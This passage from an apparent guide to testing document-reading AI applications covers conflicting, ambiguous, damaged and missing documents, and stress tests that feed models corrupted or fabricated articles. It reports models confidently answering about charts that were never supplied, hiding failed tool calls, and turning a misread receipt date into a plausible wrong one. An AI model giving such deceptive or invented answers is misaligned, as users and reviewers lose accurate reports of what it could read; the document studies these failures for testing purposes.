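With $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the application answers the questions with the highest scores and abstains on the rest. When the incorrect page came first and the target was to answer half of the questions, accuracy was 10.4 points higher than with confidence alone. However, $r$ came from a separate program trained on labelled errors from the same condition. When trained on drops in confidence instead, the program was worse at spotting errors than the model's own confidence. A team would therefore need many labelled conflicts of the type its application meets, and it may not know that type in advance.

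The study measures how easily a page sways these small models. It doesn't show whether they would have reported that the pages disagreed, because they could answer only "yes" or "no".

### Conflicts with what the model learned

When a document contradicts the model's training, researchers disagree about which answer is correct. In one item from Ming and colleagues' *FaithEval*, a fabricated text states that wood floats because it is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied text, so the expected answer is that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o got 96.3% of science questions like this one right without any text, but followed the fabricated text only 47.5% of the time. *FaithEval* counts answers based on real science as failures.

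RAGStress, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has the opposite rule and gives the model credit only for the true answer when an article gives a false one. A model that always followed its documents would do well on *FaithEval*'s science questions and badly on RAGStress. The right rule depends on the application, since one that reports what a contract says should follow the contract, while one that answers health questions shouldn't repeat a false claim. Testers have to decide which kind of application they have before they can label such an item.

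RAGStress tests five models on 700 questions under 15 conditions, for 52,500 evaluations. Twelve of the conditions combine four types of corruption with three levels of severity. *Factual corruption* replaces the true answer with a false one. *Contradiction* adds a claim that a different answer is correct. *Numeric typo* changes or drops a digit, and *relevance poisoning* adds irrelevant sentences. The other three conditions are no documents, clean documents and an unfiltered mixture. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three severities where they apply.

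| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
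| Unfiltered mixture | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose score fell from 98.6% to 27%, could answer fewer than half of the questions correctly without documents, so for most of them it had no correct answer of its own for the false article to contradict. But models that did better without documents didn't reliably do better with false ones. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents but 45 points lower under factual corruption.

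The paper describes its "contradiction" condition in two ways. The main text defines it as a wrong claim that conflicts with the model's own knowledge. According to an appendix, the article keeps the correct answer and the wrong claim comes after it, so the conflict is within one document. The results fit the appendix better, since four of the five models did better under contradiction than under factual corruption, where the correct answer is gone. The scores therefore don't isolate a conflict between the document and the model's training.

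More severe contradictions, meaning those that word the wrong claim more assertively, weren't always more harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% with subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. Three other models also did worst at the moderate level, though some of those differences may be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 88% and 90% throughout. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, wrote all the contradictions, and nobody checked whether people would rank their severity the same way. Its moderate claims may happen to be the most convincing.

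The high scores for numeric typos are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the questions are multiple choice and the corrupted article still gives the letter of the correct option. A model can ignore the wrong digit and copy the letter. An application that reads amounts from invoices can't do this, because invoices don't contain such a letter.

Multiple-choice scoring also can't show whether a model told the user about a problem. The prompt didn't ask models to flag inconsistencies, and the scoring program takes the first A, B, C or D in the response. Taken literally, this rule would score a response that begins "Both answers appear in the article" as option B. Claude Sonnet 4's 51.0% under contradiction therefore shows only how often it chose the true option.

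Every model did much better with the unfiltered mixture than with factual corruption alone, even though corrupted articles made up about 79% of the search results. The Waterloo thesis likewise found that a single helpful document among misleading ones made models considerably more robust. It also found that false documents written from scratch for the test did more damage than harmful pages from the web. A test made entirely of fabricated documents may therefore exaggerate how often an application will be misled in practice.

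For the VAT example, an open question avoids most of these scoring problems. The tester asks for the VAT on a hotel bill of £100 before tax. If the application can use knowledge from outside the documents, its response should give £17.50 under the handbook's rate and add that the standard rate has been 20% since 2011, which would make the VAT £20. Giving only "£17.50" would be a missed flag. If the application must rely on the documents alone, £17.50 with the handbook named as the source is enough, and a bare "£20" would be a failure because the handbook doesn't support it, even though it is the correct tax.

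## How do you test with ambiguous documents and requests?

A document can be complete and free of contradictions and still support two answers. For example, a cleaning contract might start on 15 January 2026 and contain this clause: "The client may end this agreement after twelve months by giving three months' notice." The client asks for the earliest month in which she can leave. If the contract only has to run for twelve months, she can leave in January 2027 by giving notice in October 2026. If she has to wait twelve months before giving notice, she can't leave until April 2027. At £1,000 a month, the difference is £3,000.

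The clause is ambiguous because it can be read in two definite ways that give different answers. A request can also be ambiguous if it leaves out a choice that changes the answer.

### Telling ambiguity from absence

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from missing information by dividing a task into two stages. The reader first turns the text into a problem, with known values, rules that connect them and a target, and then solves it. Ambiguous text fits several problems, each with its own answer. Text that is missing information fits only one problem but doesn't give enough to solve it. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The problem is clearly $y = x_0 - 1$, but the text doesn't give $x_0$, the number she started with.

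A tester can tell ambiguity from missing information by trying to list the possible answers. The contract clause supports two, "January 2027" and "April 2027". No answer can be listed for the problem about Janet's eggs because it lacks a necessary fact. The same test works for requests. "The March invoice" is ambiguous if the folder holds two March invoices, while the dog owner in AbstentionBench left out the dog's weight.

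Published test sets often label other defects as ambiguity. In one of the ambiguity recipes from Muhamed and colleagues, the question is who left a meeting early, and the log records only that it was either John or Sarah. The log is clear but doesn't contain the answer, so this is missing information. Another recipe uses the sentence "The old man the boats", which is hard to parse but has only one grammatical reading (old people crew the boats). *ClarEval* (2026) changes a request to sum the even numbers in a list into a request to "process them", which removes the goal. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of contract review, counts a period of "fifteen (30)" days as ambiguity, though it is a contradiction. Muhamed and colleagues found that models often label ambiguous items as missing information, but some of these apparent errors may be due to mislabelled test items.

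### Where a second reading comes from

| Source of ambiguity | Text | Question | Two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | "The senator phoned the governor before she entered the chamber." | Who entered the chamber? | The senator, or the governor |
| Date | Monthly sales of a firm whose financial year starts in October | What were sales in the first quarter of 2025? | The total for January to March 2025, or for October to December 2024 |
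| Unit | "Maximum load: 10 tons" | What is the limit in pounds? | 20,000 (US tons), or 22,400 (British tons) |
| Undefined term | "Senior staff receive a bonus." | Does a 60-year-old junior clerk get one? | Yes, if "senior" refers to age. No, if it refers to rank |
| Level of detail | "The rent is £24,000 a year." | What is the rent for February 2026? | £2,000 by the month, or £1,841 by the day |

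The senator example comes from Muhamed and colleagues' recipes. GPT-5.2 asked whether a quarter was financial or calendar in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when office-work agents ask questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "seniority", which could mean age, role or joining date.

When a question requires more detail than the document gives, the answer is usually absent. If a data sheet names only a laptop's chipset, no interpretation of it will reveal how many arithmetic units each core has. The rent example is ambiguous because the reader can calculate a monthly figure in two reasonable ways.

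When a document leaves a term undefined, the model may confidently define it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park, and an American judge who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". The paper warns that a single fluent answer hides the competing readings that the dispute is about. The expected response to a test item with an undefined term shouldn't be a dictionary definition.

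### Building an item with two live readings

It is safest to write the two readings and their answers before writing the text. If the tester can't think of two different answers, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that question. For the cleaning contract, the tester starts from the January and April readings, writes a clause that fits both, and removes anything else in the contract that would show which reading is correct.

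The question asks for a month, and the contract starts in the middle of one, so that the answer is the same whether twelve months from 15 January end on the 14th or the 15th. Readers may disagree about the exact day, and the test isn't meant to cover that second ambiguity.

| Version | What the contract contains | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The original clause | Both months, with the reading behind each |
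| Mild | The original clause, and a schedule with the entry "Earliest end date: 15 January 2027" | January 2027 |
| Clean, early date | "The client may leave at any time after the first twelve months and may give the required three months' notice before then." | January 2027 |
| Clean, late date | "Once twelve months have passed, the client may give three months' notice." | April 2027 |

The two clean versions catch a model that always picks the earlier or the later date.

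Next, independent readers answer the question without seeing the intended readings, and quote the words they relied on. After they answer, the tester shows them both answers and asks whether each is reasonable. Five readers are too few. If 30% of people would choose the less common reading, there is a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) that none of the five does. With ten readers, the chance is under 3%. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the other reading isn't a serious alternative and the item belongs among the mild ones. Running one model ten times can't replace ten readers, because it measures only that model's tendencies.

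The readers also need the same documents as the model. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that AmbigQA showed in 2020 that over half of the questions in a widely used dataset had several plausible answers. Su and Cardie give the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. If an archive holds only the 1982 cast list, the application should simply answer and name the version.

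*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses only AmbigQA questions that annotators consistently marked as ambiguous or consistently marked as unambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the borderline questions, where an application's judgement matters most.

### Both answers, a question or an assumption

The right response depends largely on whether the ambiguity is in the document or in the request. The client didn't write the cleaning contract, so asking her which reading she meant is pointless. She needs both answers, each with its condition: "January 2027 if the contract only has to run for twelve months, or April 2027 if you have to wait twelve months before giving notice. Check with the supplier before October, because the earlier date requires notice by then."

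When a request is ambiguous, the user usually knows what she meant, so the application can ask. If there are only two readings and both answers are short, it is quicker to give both. Asking is better when there are many readings. If someone wants a list of "high-performing senior staff", and there are three ways to measure performance and three to define seniority, the application would have to produce nine lists to cover them all.

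A good clarifying question is decisive, meaning that any likely reply leaves only one answer to the original request. Li, Kim and Wang define a *sufficient set* as a set of unknown values that would determine the target if known, and the ideal question asks about the smallest such set. If a request doesn't define "senior", the question "Do you mean age, role or joining date?" isn't decisive, because a user who replies "age" still hasn't given the age limit. "Who counts as senior, for example everyone over 50 or every manager?" will probably get both the criterion and any limit.

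Stating an assumption is best when one reading is much more likely and a mistake is easy to correct. The earlier rule for conflicts also applies, with $c$ as the penalty for interrupting the user. The answer has to include the assumption, as in "£2,000, assuming equal monthly payments."

An unattended pipeline can act on the safer assumption about the cleaning contract, as with the invoice whose due date is unclear. It could budget for fees until April 2027 and remind someone to query the clause before October 2026.

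A test should accept every response that suits the setting. For example, a user might ask how many pages "this document" has when the text mentions two documents. "The proposal has 20 pages and the contract has 30" should pass, although the answer-or-refuse protocol of Muhamed and colleagues has no category for that response.

### Do models ask?

Models mostly don't ask for clarification of an ambiguous request unless the prompt tells them to. Su and Cardie gave ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were asked only to answer, even the Claude models, which sought clarification most often, did so in only about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given retrieved passages.

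Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. Most of the models also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence that they detect it. The grading categories were answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a response that covered both readings would have counted as an answer.

*QuestBench* tests whether a model can pick the right question from a list. Each problem lacks one necessary fact, except for some planning problems where the right choice is "No questions needed". OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91.3% of school maths problems but only 49.9% of logic puzzles and 42.3% of planning problems. Part of the gap comes from the number of options, which averaged 3.5 for the maths problems, about 38 for the logic puzzles and about 46 for the planning problems.

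Li, Kim and Wang argue that a model that can solve a complete problem may still not know what to ask when a fact is missing. When they kept only the problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its accuracy at choosing what to ask barely changed on logic puzzles. For GPT-4o, however, this filter removed none of the 1,150 puzzles, so its accuracy of 27.4% couldn't have changed. A model could easily pass the filter by guessing, because the restored puzzles had true-or-false answers and one success among several versions was enough to keep a puzzle. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

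Newer experiments test agents, which carry out tasks with tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or restrictions ambiguous or missing. It tested five current models, each in four *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. Success fell to 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one, partly because no one replied to agents that stopped to ask.

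When restrictions were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a rule every time, so their success rate was zero. That figure is a poor measure of judgement, because the graders enforced rules that the agents had never seen. The 33.7% success rate with ambiguous restrictions is more informative. Agents seldom asked about restrictions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full replies to the agents' questions would have added only about 3 percentage points, compared with 24 for missing goals. A document pipeline that can take actions therefore needs test items about its own permissions, such as an instruction to pay "routine invoices" without approval.

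Letting a model ask all its questions beforehand can help an unattended job. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs. Each model could question a simulated client without limit, then built the software with no further replies. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements supplied |
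|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking clarifying questions closed more than half of the gap for both models. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, reached 67% after asking. The instructions told the models to clarify important details, so these results show how much asking helps, but not whether the models would have asked unprompted.

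### What needless questions cost

*SWE-Clar* set no limit on questions, but a real client would lose patience. Dutta and colleagues measured this burden on the user with a simulated user who has one reading of the question in mind and reveals only the choices that define it. If the model asks about anything else, the user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". The table shows GPT-5.4's results on AmbigQA questions under three prompts. The first three columns are averages per conversation.

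| Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Tuned | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds but more than doubled the length of the conversation. The same prompt did better on requests for charts, where it raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. The tuned prompt did best on all three of Dutta and colleagues' datasets, though they had refined it on conversations from those datasets.

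The test also penalizes guessing heavily. It turns 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, so a model that always guesses one valid reading can be right immediately in only 31% of them, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score without guidance. Real users mean the common reading more often than the rare one, so a sensible assumption would be right more often in practice.

Each irrelevant question carries a weight of

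$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1-r/k}},$$

where $I$ is the number of sensible readings, $k$ is the number of choices the user has in mind and $r$ is how many of them are settled. With four readings and two choices, an irrelevant question counts as a quarter at the start, a half after one choice is settled and one after both are. This seems fair, but the test's author decides what is relevant, so a reasonable question that the author didn't foresee also incurs a penalty.

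Other tests use simpler rules. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts conversations in which a model keeps asking questions after every point is settled, and reports how often it answers clear requests directly. In *LHAW* (2026), graders flag questions about anything the task already states. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) records how often the test has to force an answer because the model never stops asking questions.

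The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure, on its own, of how well it handles ambiguity. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%, while a Claude model asked far less often and succeeded in 11%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking lowered the success rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) varied the limit on questions in simulated airline and retail tasks. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then fell as the limit increased. In the search tasks of *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a second question helped every model but a third helped only some, and which model did best depended on the limit. Testers should therefore limit the model to the number of questions their own users would tolerate.

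For the cleaning contract, a tester can run all four versions with the same prompt and count any question the application asks about the notice period as needless if the version is mild or clean. For ambiguous requests, the tester should script one reply to the application's clarifying question for each interpretation of the request, and check that the final answer changes with the reply. If the answer stays the same, the question wasted the user's time.

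## How do you test with damaged, unreadable or absent files?

Suppose the owner of a holiday home asks an application what excess (the part of a claim she has to pay herself) her insurance policy sets for water damage. Page 3 of the six-page policy gives £350. The scanner may have skipped that page, a crease may have made £350 read as £850, or the upload may have failed. The program that opened the file may have recorded a problem, but the model has only the text that reached it.

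The table lists the main faults in the order of what goes wrong with the file, the page and the delivery.

| Fault | How to produce it | What the model receives | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or corrupt file | Cut off the last third of the file's bytes, or overwrite some in the middle | Nothing, or only the pages the parser could recover | The parser's error message. The model may notice text that stops mid-sentence |
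| Wrong encoding | Save the text in one character encoding and read it in another | "Â£350" or "�350" | A count of odd characters, or the model |
| Missing pages | Delete page 3 from the PDF | The other five pages, run together | Printed page numbers, or a record of the original length |
| Scan noise | Blur the page image, or photograph a printout in poor light | Text with wrong or missing characters | A low confidence score from the OCR program. The model may notice an implausible word |
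| Lost reading order | Read a two-column page straight across | Alternating lines from the two columns | The model, if sentences break. It is less likely to notice in a list of amounts |
| Flattened layout | Extract a form as plain text, without positions | Labels far from their values, or ticks far from their boxes | Software that compares the text with the page layout. The model sometimes can |
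| Failed upload | Send the question with no file or an empty one | The question alone | The software, with certainty. The model can if the question mentions a file |

An encoding maps stored bytes to characters, and using the wrong one can cause mild or serious errors. If a program reads UTF-8 text as Windows-1252, "£350" becomes "Â£350", which a reader can easily correct. If it reads Windows-1252 text as UTF-8, it can't decode the bytes for the pound and euro signs and usually replaces each with "�", so £350 and €350 both become "�350". If the policy uses both currencies, the application should report 350 and say that the currency symbol is unreadable.

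Missing pages also need two versions. Deleting page 3 of a six-page PDF leaves a valid five-page file, so a program that extracts all five pages will not report an error. The only sign may be a footer that jumps from "2 of 6" to "4 of 6", and some extraction tools discard footers. If page 3 is in the file but too faint to read, the software can detect that only five of the six pages produced text. In both versions, the tester must check that no other page repeats the £350, as with facts deleted from undamaged text.

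### What OCR errors do to answers

OCR finds the regions of writing in a page image, recognises the characters in each region and puts the regions in order. Some systems use a separate component for each step, while others use a single model for the whole page, sometimes a general-purpose language model that accepts images.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, followed OCR errors through retrieval to the final answer. Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages from seven kinds of document, including laws, manuals and newspapers. It distinguishes *semantic noise*, which changes what the text says (such as a wrong digit), from *formatting noise*, which changes only its markup (such as stray bold markers).

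To make realistic semantic noise, one annotator distorted page images with effects such as watermarks and thickened letters, adjusting the settings until a colleague could not tell the altered pages from naturally damaged ones. Three OCR programs then read the pages at three levels of distortion. For formatting noise, the researchers applied rules that added, removed or converted markup in the correct text.

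They measured severity by the share of questions whose supporting text had changed, so they could compare the two kinds of noise at similar strength. When semantic noise affected more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and models lost nearly half their performance. Search by meaning held up no better than search by keywords. Formatting noise barely affected questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it reduced retrieval scores by up to 12.7% and answer scores by up to 9.1%.

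Replacing Qwen2-7B with the 72-billion-parameter version raised the share of questions answered correctly despite OCR errors by 9.4 points under formatting noise but only 3.5 points under semantic noise. One would expect this, because a better model can ignore stray markup but can't recover a digit that is no longer in the text.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the best OCR system on average, but not for every type of question. With its text, the complete RAG systems scored 31.1 out of 100, compared with 36.1 with the correct text. On questions that required joining separated paragraphs in the right order, they scored only 8.8 with its text and 17.8 with text from MinerU, which is built from separate components. A team that handles newspapers or two-column reports should therefore test reading order separately.

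OHRBench scores answers by their word overlap with the correct answer, so a model that reports an amount as unreadable scores about as badly as one that gives a wrong amount. The benchmark therefore measures how many correct answers are lost to OCR errors, but not how many unsupported answers those errors cause. The models tested on it date from 2024.

### Complete records with wrong values

A newer experiment shows how a damaged document can produce a tidy record. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) asked five small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters) to extract fields from forms and receipts. Each model received either the correct text or the output of one of three OCR programs. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of receipts, SROIE and CORD. The prompt listed the four fields to extract for SROIE, but the model had to find the fields itself for CORD.

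| Source of text | SROIE: fields returned | SROIE: exact values | CORD: fields returned | CORD: exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 99.5 | 68.7 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| PaddleOCR | 99.4 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 48.6 |
| EasyOCR | 98.7 | 42.4 | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| Tesseract | 93.9 | 43.3 | 27.3 | 14.7 |

Anvari concludes that OCR errors damage the extracted values more than the model's ability to identify fields. The SROIE results are weak evidence for this, because a field counts as returned if its name appears in the output, whatever the value. A model could score 100% by copying the four field names from the prompt. On CORD, where the model had no list to copy, the share of fields returned also fell sharply. A record with every field filled in therefore doesn't show that the application could read the document.

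One receipt was dated 7/6/2016. PaddleOCR read the date as "7/0z018", and Qwen2.5-7B returned 7/02/2018. A reviewer or a simple format check would have caught the stray "z", but the model replaced the damaged string with a valid date, which would pass such a check. The application should have reported the date as unreadable and quoted the damaged string. To find cases like this, testers should compare the output with both the extracted text and the correct answer.

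Losing the reading order can also produce plausible but wrong values. On another receipt, a cheese bread cost 7,000 and the whole bill came to 88,000. PaddleOCR shifted the prices relative to the items, putting the 88,000 total beside the bread. Every number was still correct, so checking individual digits would have found no error. Adding up the item prices would have exposed the shift, because the displaced prices no longer add up to 88,000.

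The model that did best on correct text was no longer the best on OCR text in 10 of the 27 comparisons across datasets, OCR programs and measures. Anvari turned off PaddleOCR's page straightening and tested no large models, so a well-configured system may do much better. The scores also exclude invented fields and warnings, which a tester would need to count separately. Even so, a team should compare models on text from its own OCR system, because a ranking based on clean text may not hold.

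### Why one level of damage isn't enough

Tong and colleagues call the dip in their U-shaped curve, where models did worst at intermediate levels of damage, the "Text Uncanny Valley". They measured the severity of the damage (spaces inside words, as in "int er nation al") as

$$\text{fragmentation rate} = \frac{\text{spaces inserted}}{\text{gaps between letters within words}}.$$

The word "cat" has two gaps between letters, so "c at" has a rate of one half. At a rate of 1, every gap has a space.

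Their explanation involves *tokens*, the units in which a model reads text, often whole words or common parts of words. Clean text gives the model familiar tokens, and fully spaced text gives it single letters. They suggest that models have a workable method for each, but that neither method suits moderately broken text, which mixes whole words with irregular fragments. Consistent with this, adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't remove the dip for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Extra reasoning didn't remove it for GPT-5.2 either, though it raised the model's scores at every level.

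Another part of their evidence is weaker. When they put spaces only after the first letter of each word, the U-shape mostly disappeared in contracts and maths texts, and they attribute this to the regular pattern. But a five-letter word has four gaps, so filling only the first gives a rate of at most 25%. The regular version therefore always had far fewer spaces than the fully spaced text on which models had recovered. This lower maximum severity, not the regular pattern, might explain why they didn't recover.

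The curve also varies with the model and the material. Grok-4.1-Fast mostly got worse as the rate rose, and DeepSeek-V3 did badly throughout. On code changes, a few inserted spaces, perhaps by breaking up long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword", improved the scores of all three models that showed the U-shape, so testing only at that mild level would have made damage look helpful.

A team could test the same documents at rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, placing the spaces at random several times at each rate. Tong and colleagues describe moderate fragmentation as typical of OCR. The team can check this by measuring the rate in its own transcripts, then add test rates around the values it finds.

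Only some faults change the expected response as they become more severe. Inserted spaces leave all the letters and digits in place, so the model should still answer £350 when the text reads "£ 3 5 0", and declining would be an over-refusal. Blur can destroy information, so for each blurred item, the tester should have one person read the page image and another read only the extracted text. If the amount is readable in the image but not in the text, the model is right to say it can't read the amount, but the application has still failed to extract it from the page.

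### When the content never arrives

The most extreme version of these tests removes the content and leaves a question that refers to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. A grader classified 87% of responses as deceptive for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5 describes the same result as confident answers about images that weren't there.

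The drop is large, but the test closely resembled the model's training. OpenAI had removed important content from training tasks and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for saying that it couldn't complete them. On AbstentionBench, whose questions have less obvious gaps, the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. Learning to report a missing chart may therefore do little to help a model notice that a policy is missing page 3.

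*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and broader test. The researchers gave 28 models 1,116 laboratory questions with and without their images, which include spectra and microscope pictures. They had already removed or revised any questions they found answerable from the text alone. Without the images, the models explicitly said that evidence was missing and withheld an answer in 2,888 of 31,248 responses, or 9.2%. The table gives percentages for four recent models.

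| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Cited the missing image and withheld an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 19.2 | 48.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 |

Without the images, Gemini 4 Argon gave more correct answers than GPT-6 Astra because it attempted nearly every question. Astra withheld an answer almost half the time, but about 38% of the answers it did give were correct, compared with about 32% for Argon. Scoring by accuracy when a document is missing therefore rewards a model for answering without it, which is the behaviour the tester wants to catch.

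The 9.2% understates how often the models told the user that the image was missing. The prompt asked for an answer, and Han and colleagues counted a guess with a warning as an attempted answer. A response such as "The image is missing, but the peak is probably at 1,700" therefore doesn't count towards the 9.2%. A tester should record three outcomes separately: withholding an answer because the content is missing, guessing with a warning, and guessing without one.

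This difference in scoring may help explain why the two tests' results seem to conflict. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers to only 9% of CharXiv questions without charts, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol withheld an answer on only 15% of the laboratory questions without images. The questions and prompts also differed, so these figures don't show that the later model was worse. An instruction to always return an answer could change the result, so a team should run the test with its own prompt.

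Newer models weren't consistently more likely to acknowledge missing images. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did so about three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 never did in 1,116 questions, although safety filters blocked some of its responses, and Claude Opus 5.5 did in 3.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at a related skill, seeking missing context on health questions, although it was more precise when it had enough information.

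### Passing the extraction status to the model

The software around the model can often detect a fault that the model can't. If the upload failed or the extracted text is empty, the software should return a readable error without calling the model. If only part of the file is unreadable, the right response depends on the question, so the software should identify that part in the model's input. It could add a status line such as "policy.pdf: 6 pages in file, 5 extracted, no text from page 3".

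A model may ignore a warning. In another test, OpenAI disabled web-browsing tools or made them return error codes. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. The test didn't include document status lines, so it is only indirect evidence about them. The *AbsenceBench* results are more hopeful, since markers at the gaps helped models identify missing lines. A status line still has to be tested in the application that will use it.

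For the insurance policy, the tester can vary the file and the status line separately:

| What the model receives | Status line | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| All six pages | All pages extracted | The excess is £350 |
| All pages except page 6 | No text from page 6 | The excess is £350 according to page 3, but page 6 was unreadable |
| All pages except page 3 | None | The supplied text doesn't give the excess |
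| All pages except page 3 | No text from page 3 | The excess may be on page 3, which was unreadable. Please upload that page again |

Comparing the last two rows shows how much the status line adds. If the model invents an excess without the line and reports the unreadable page with it, the line works. If it gives the same answer in both cases, the developer has to change the prompt or have the software handle the failure. The row with page 6 missing tests whether the model declines whenever it sees a warning. The model should still answer the question there, but mentioning page 6 is useful because an unread page could contain an amendment.

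If someone deletes page 3 of a six-page file, a status of "5 of 5 pages extracted" is correct but could lead the model to treat the file as complete. The software should therefore compare the count with the total printed on the pages (as in "page 2 of 6") or with a record from the sender, and report when neither is available. The tester can include a file with a page missing and a "5 of 5" status, and check whether the model still detects the jump in page numbers.

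Many OCR programs also give each word or line a confidence score. A page average can hide one badly read word. If 399 words score 0.99 and the excess scores 0.30, the average is still 0.988. The software should pass on the score for the amount itself, preferably with an explanation such as "the amount on page 3 is hard to read". To test whether the score affects the response, the tester can keep the text "£350" fixed and change only the score. At 0.99 the application should simply answer, while at 0.30 it should give the figure as a doubtful reading and ask the user to check page 3.

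The confidence scores need checking too, because an OCR program can give a misread digit a high score. The tester should compare a sample of amounts that scored above 0.95 with the page images and count the errors. If two in a hundred are wrong, an application that pays claims still needs another check on the amount, such as comparing it with the same figure elsewhere in the policy.

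## How do you test with faulty tables?

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of her water use from Monday to Friday and asks for the daily average. One cell is blank, one is in cubic metres instead of litres, and one contains −1. The application replies, "You used about 255 litres a day." The reply looks normal, but her real average was nearly twice that.

This section covers faults that were already in a table's cells when somebody saved it. Tables garbled by text extraction count as damaged files. In running text, a misread word often leaves an odd sentence that a reader can catch, but a calculation reduces a whole column to one number, so the user no longer sees the cell that caused the error. The tester therefore has to know which cells are faulty and work out in advance the result of each way of treating them.

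### Five ways to average one column

| Day | Litres used |
|---|---|
| Monday | 420 |
| Tuesday | |
| Wednesday | 0.48 m3 |
| Thursday | −1 |
| Friday | 600 |

No household uses −1 litres of water, but some programs write −1 when a meter sends no reading. An application could treat these cells in several ways:

| Treatment | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Use the numbers as they stand and skip the blank | (420 + 0.48 − 1 + 600) ÷ 4 | 254.87 |
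| Do the same but count the blank as zero | (420 + 0 + 0.48 − 1 + 600) ÷ 5 | 203.90 |
| Exclude all three faulty days | (420 + 600) ÷ 2 | 510 |
| Convert Wednesday and exclude the other two | (420 + 480 + 600) ÷ 3 | 500 |
| Convert Wednesday and fill the other two with the average | (420 + 500 + 480 + 500 + 600) ÷ 5 | 500 |

Nothing in the table justifies the first two treatments, which use the faulty cells without mentioning the faults. A model can easily do the first by accident, because pandas, a Python library that models often use for tables, skips blanks by default.

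Excluding all three days would discard Wednesday's reading, which the application can recover with certainty as 480 litres because the cell states its unit. Nothing in the column determines the amounts for Tuesday and Thursday, so the application should exclude those days. The resulting 500 is exact for the three remaining days but only an estimate for all five, and a poor one if the meter tends to fail on days of heavy use.

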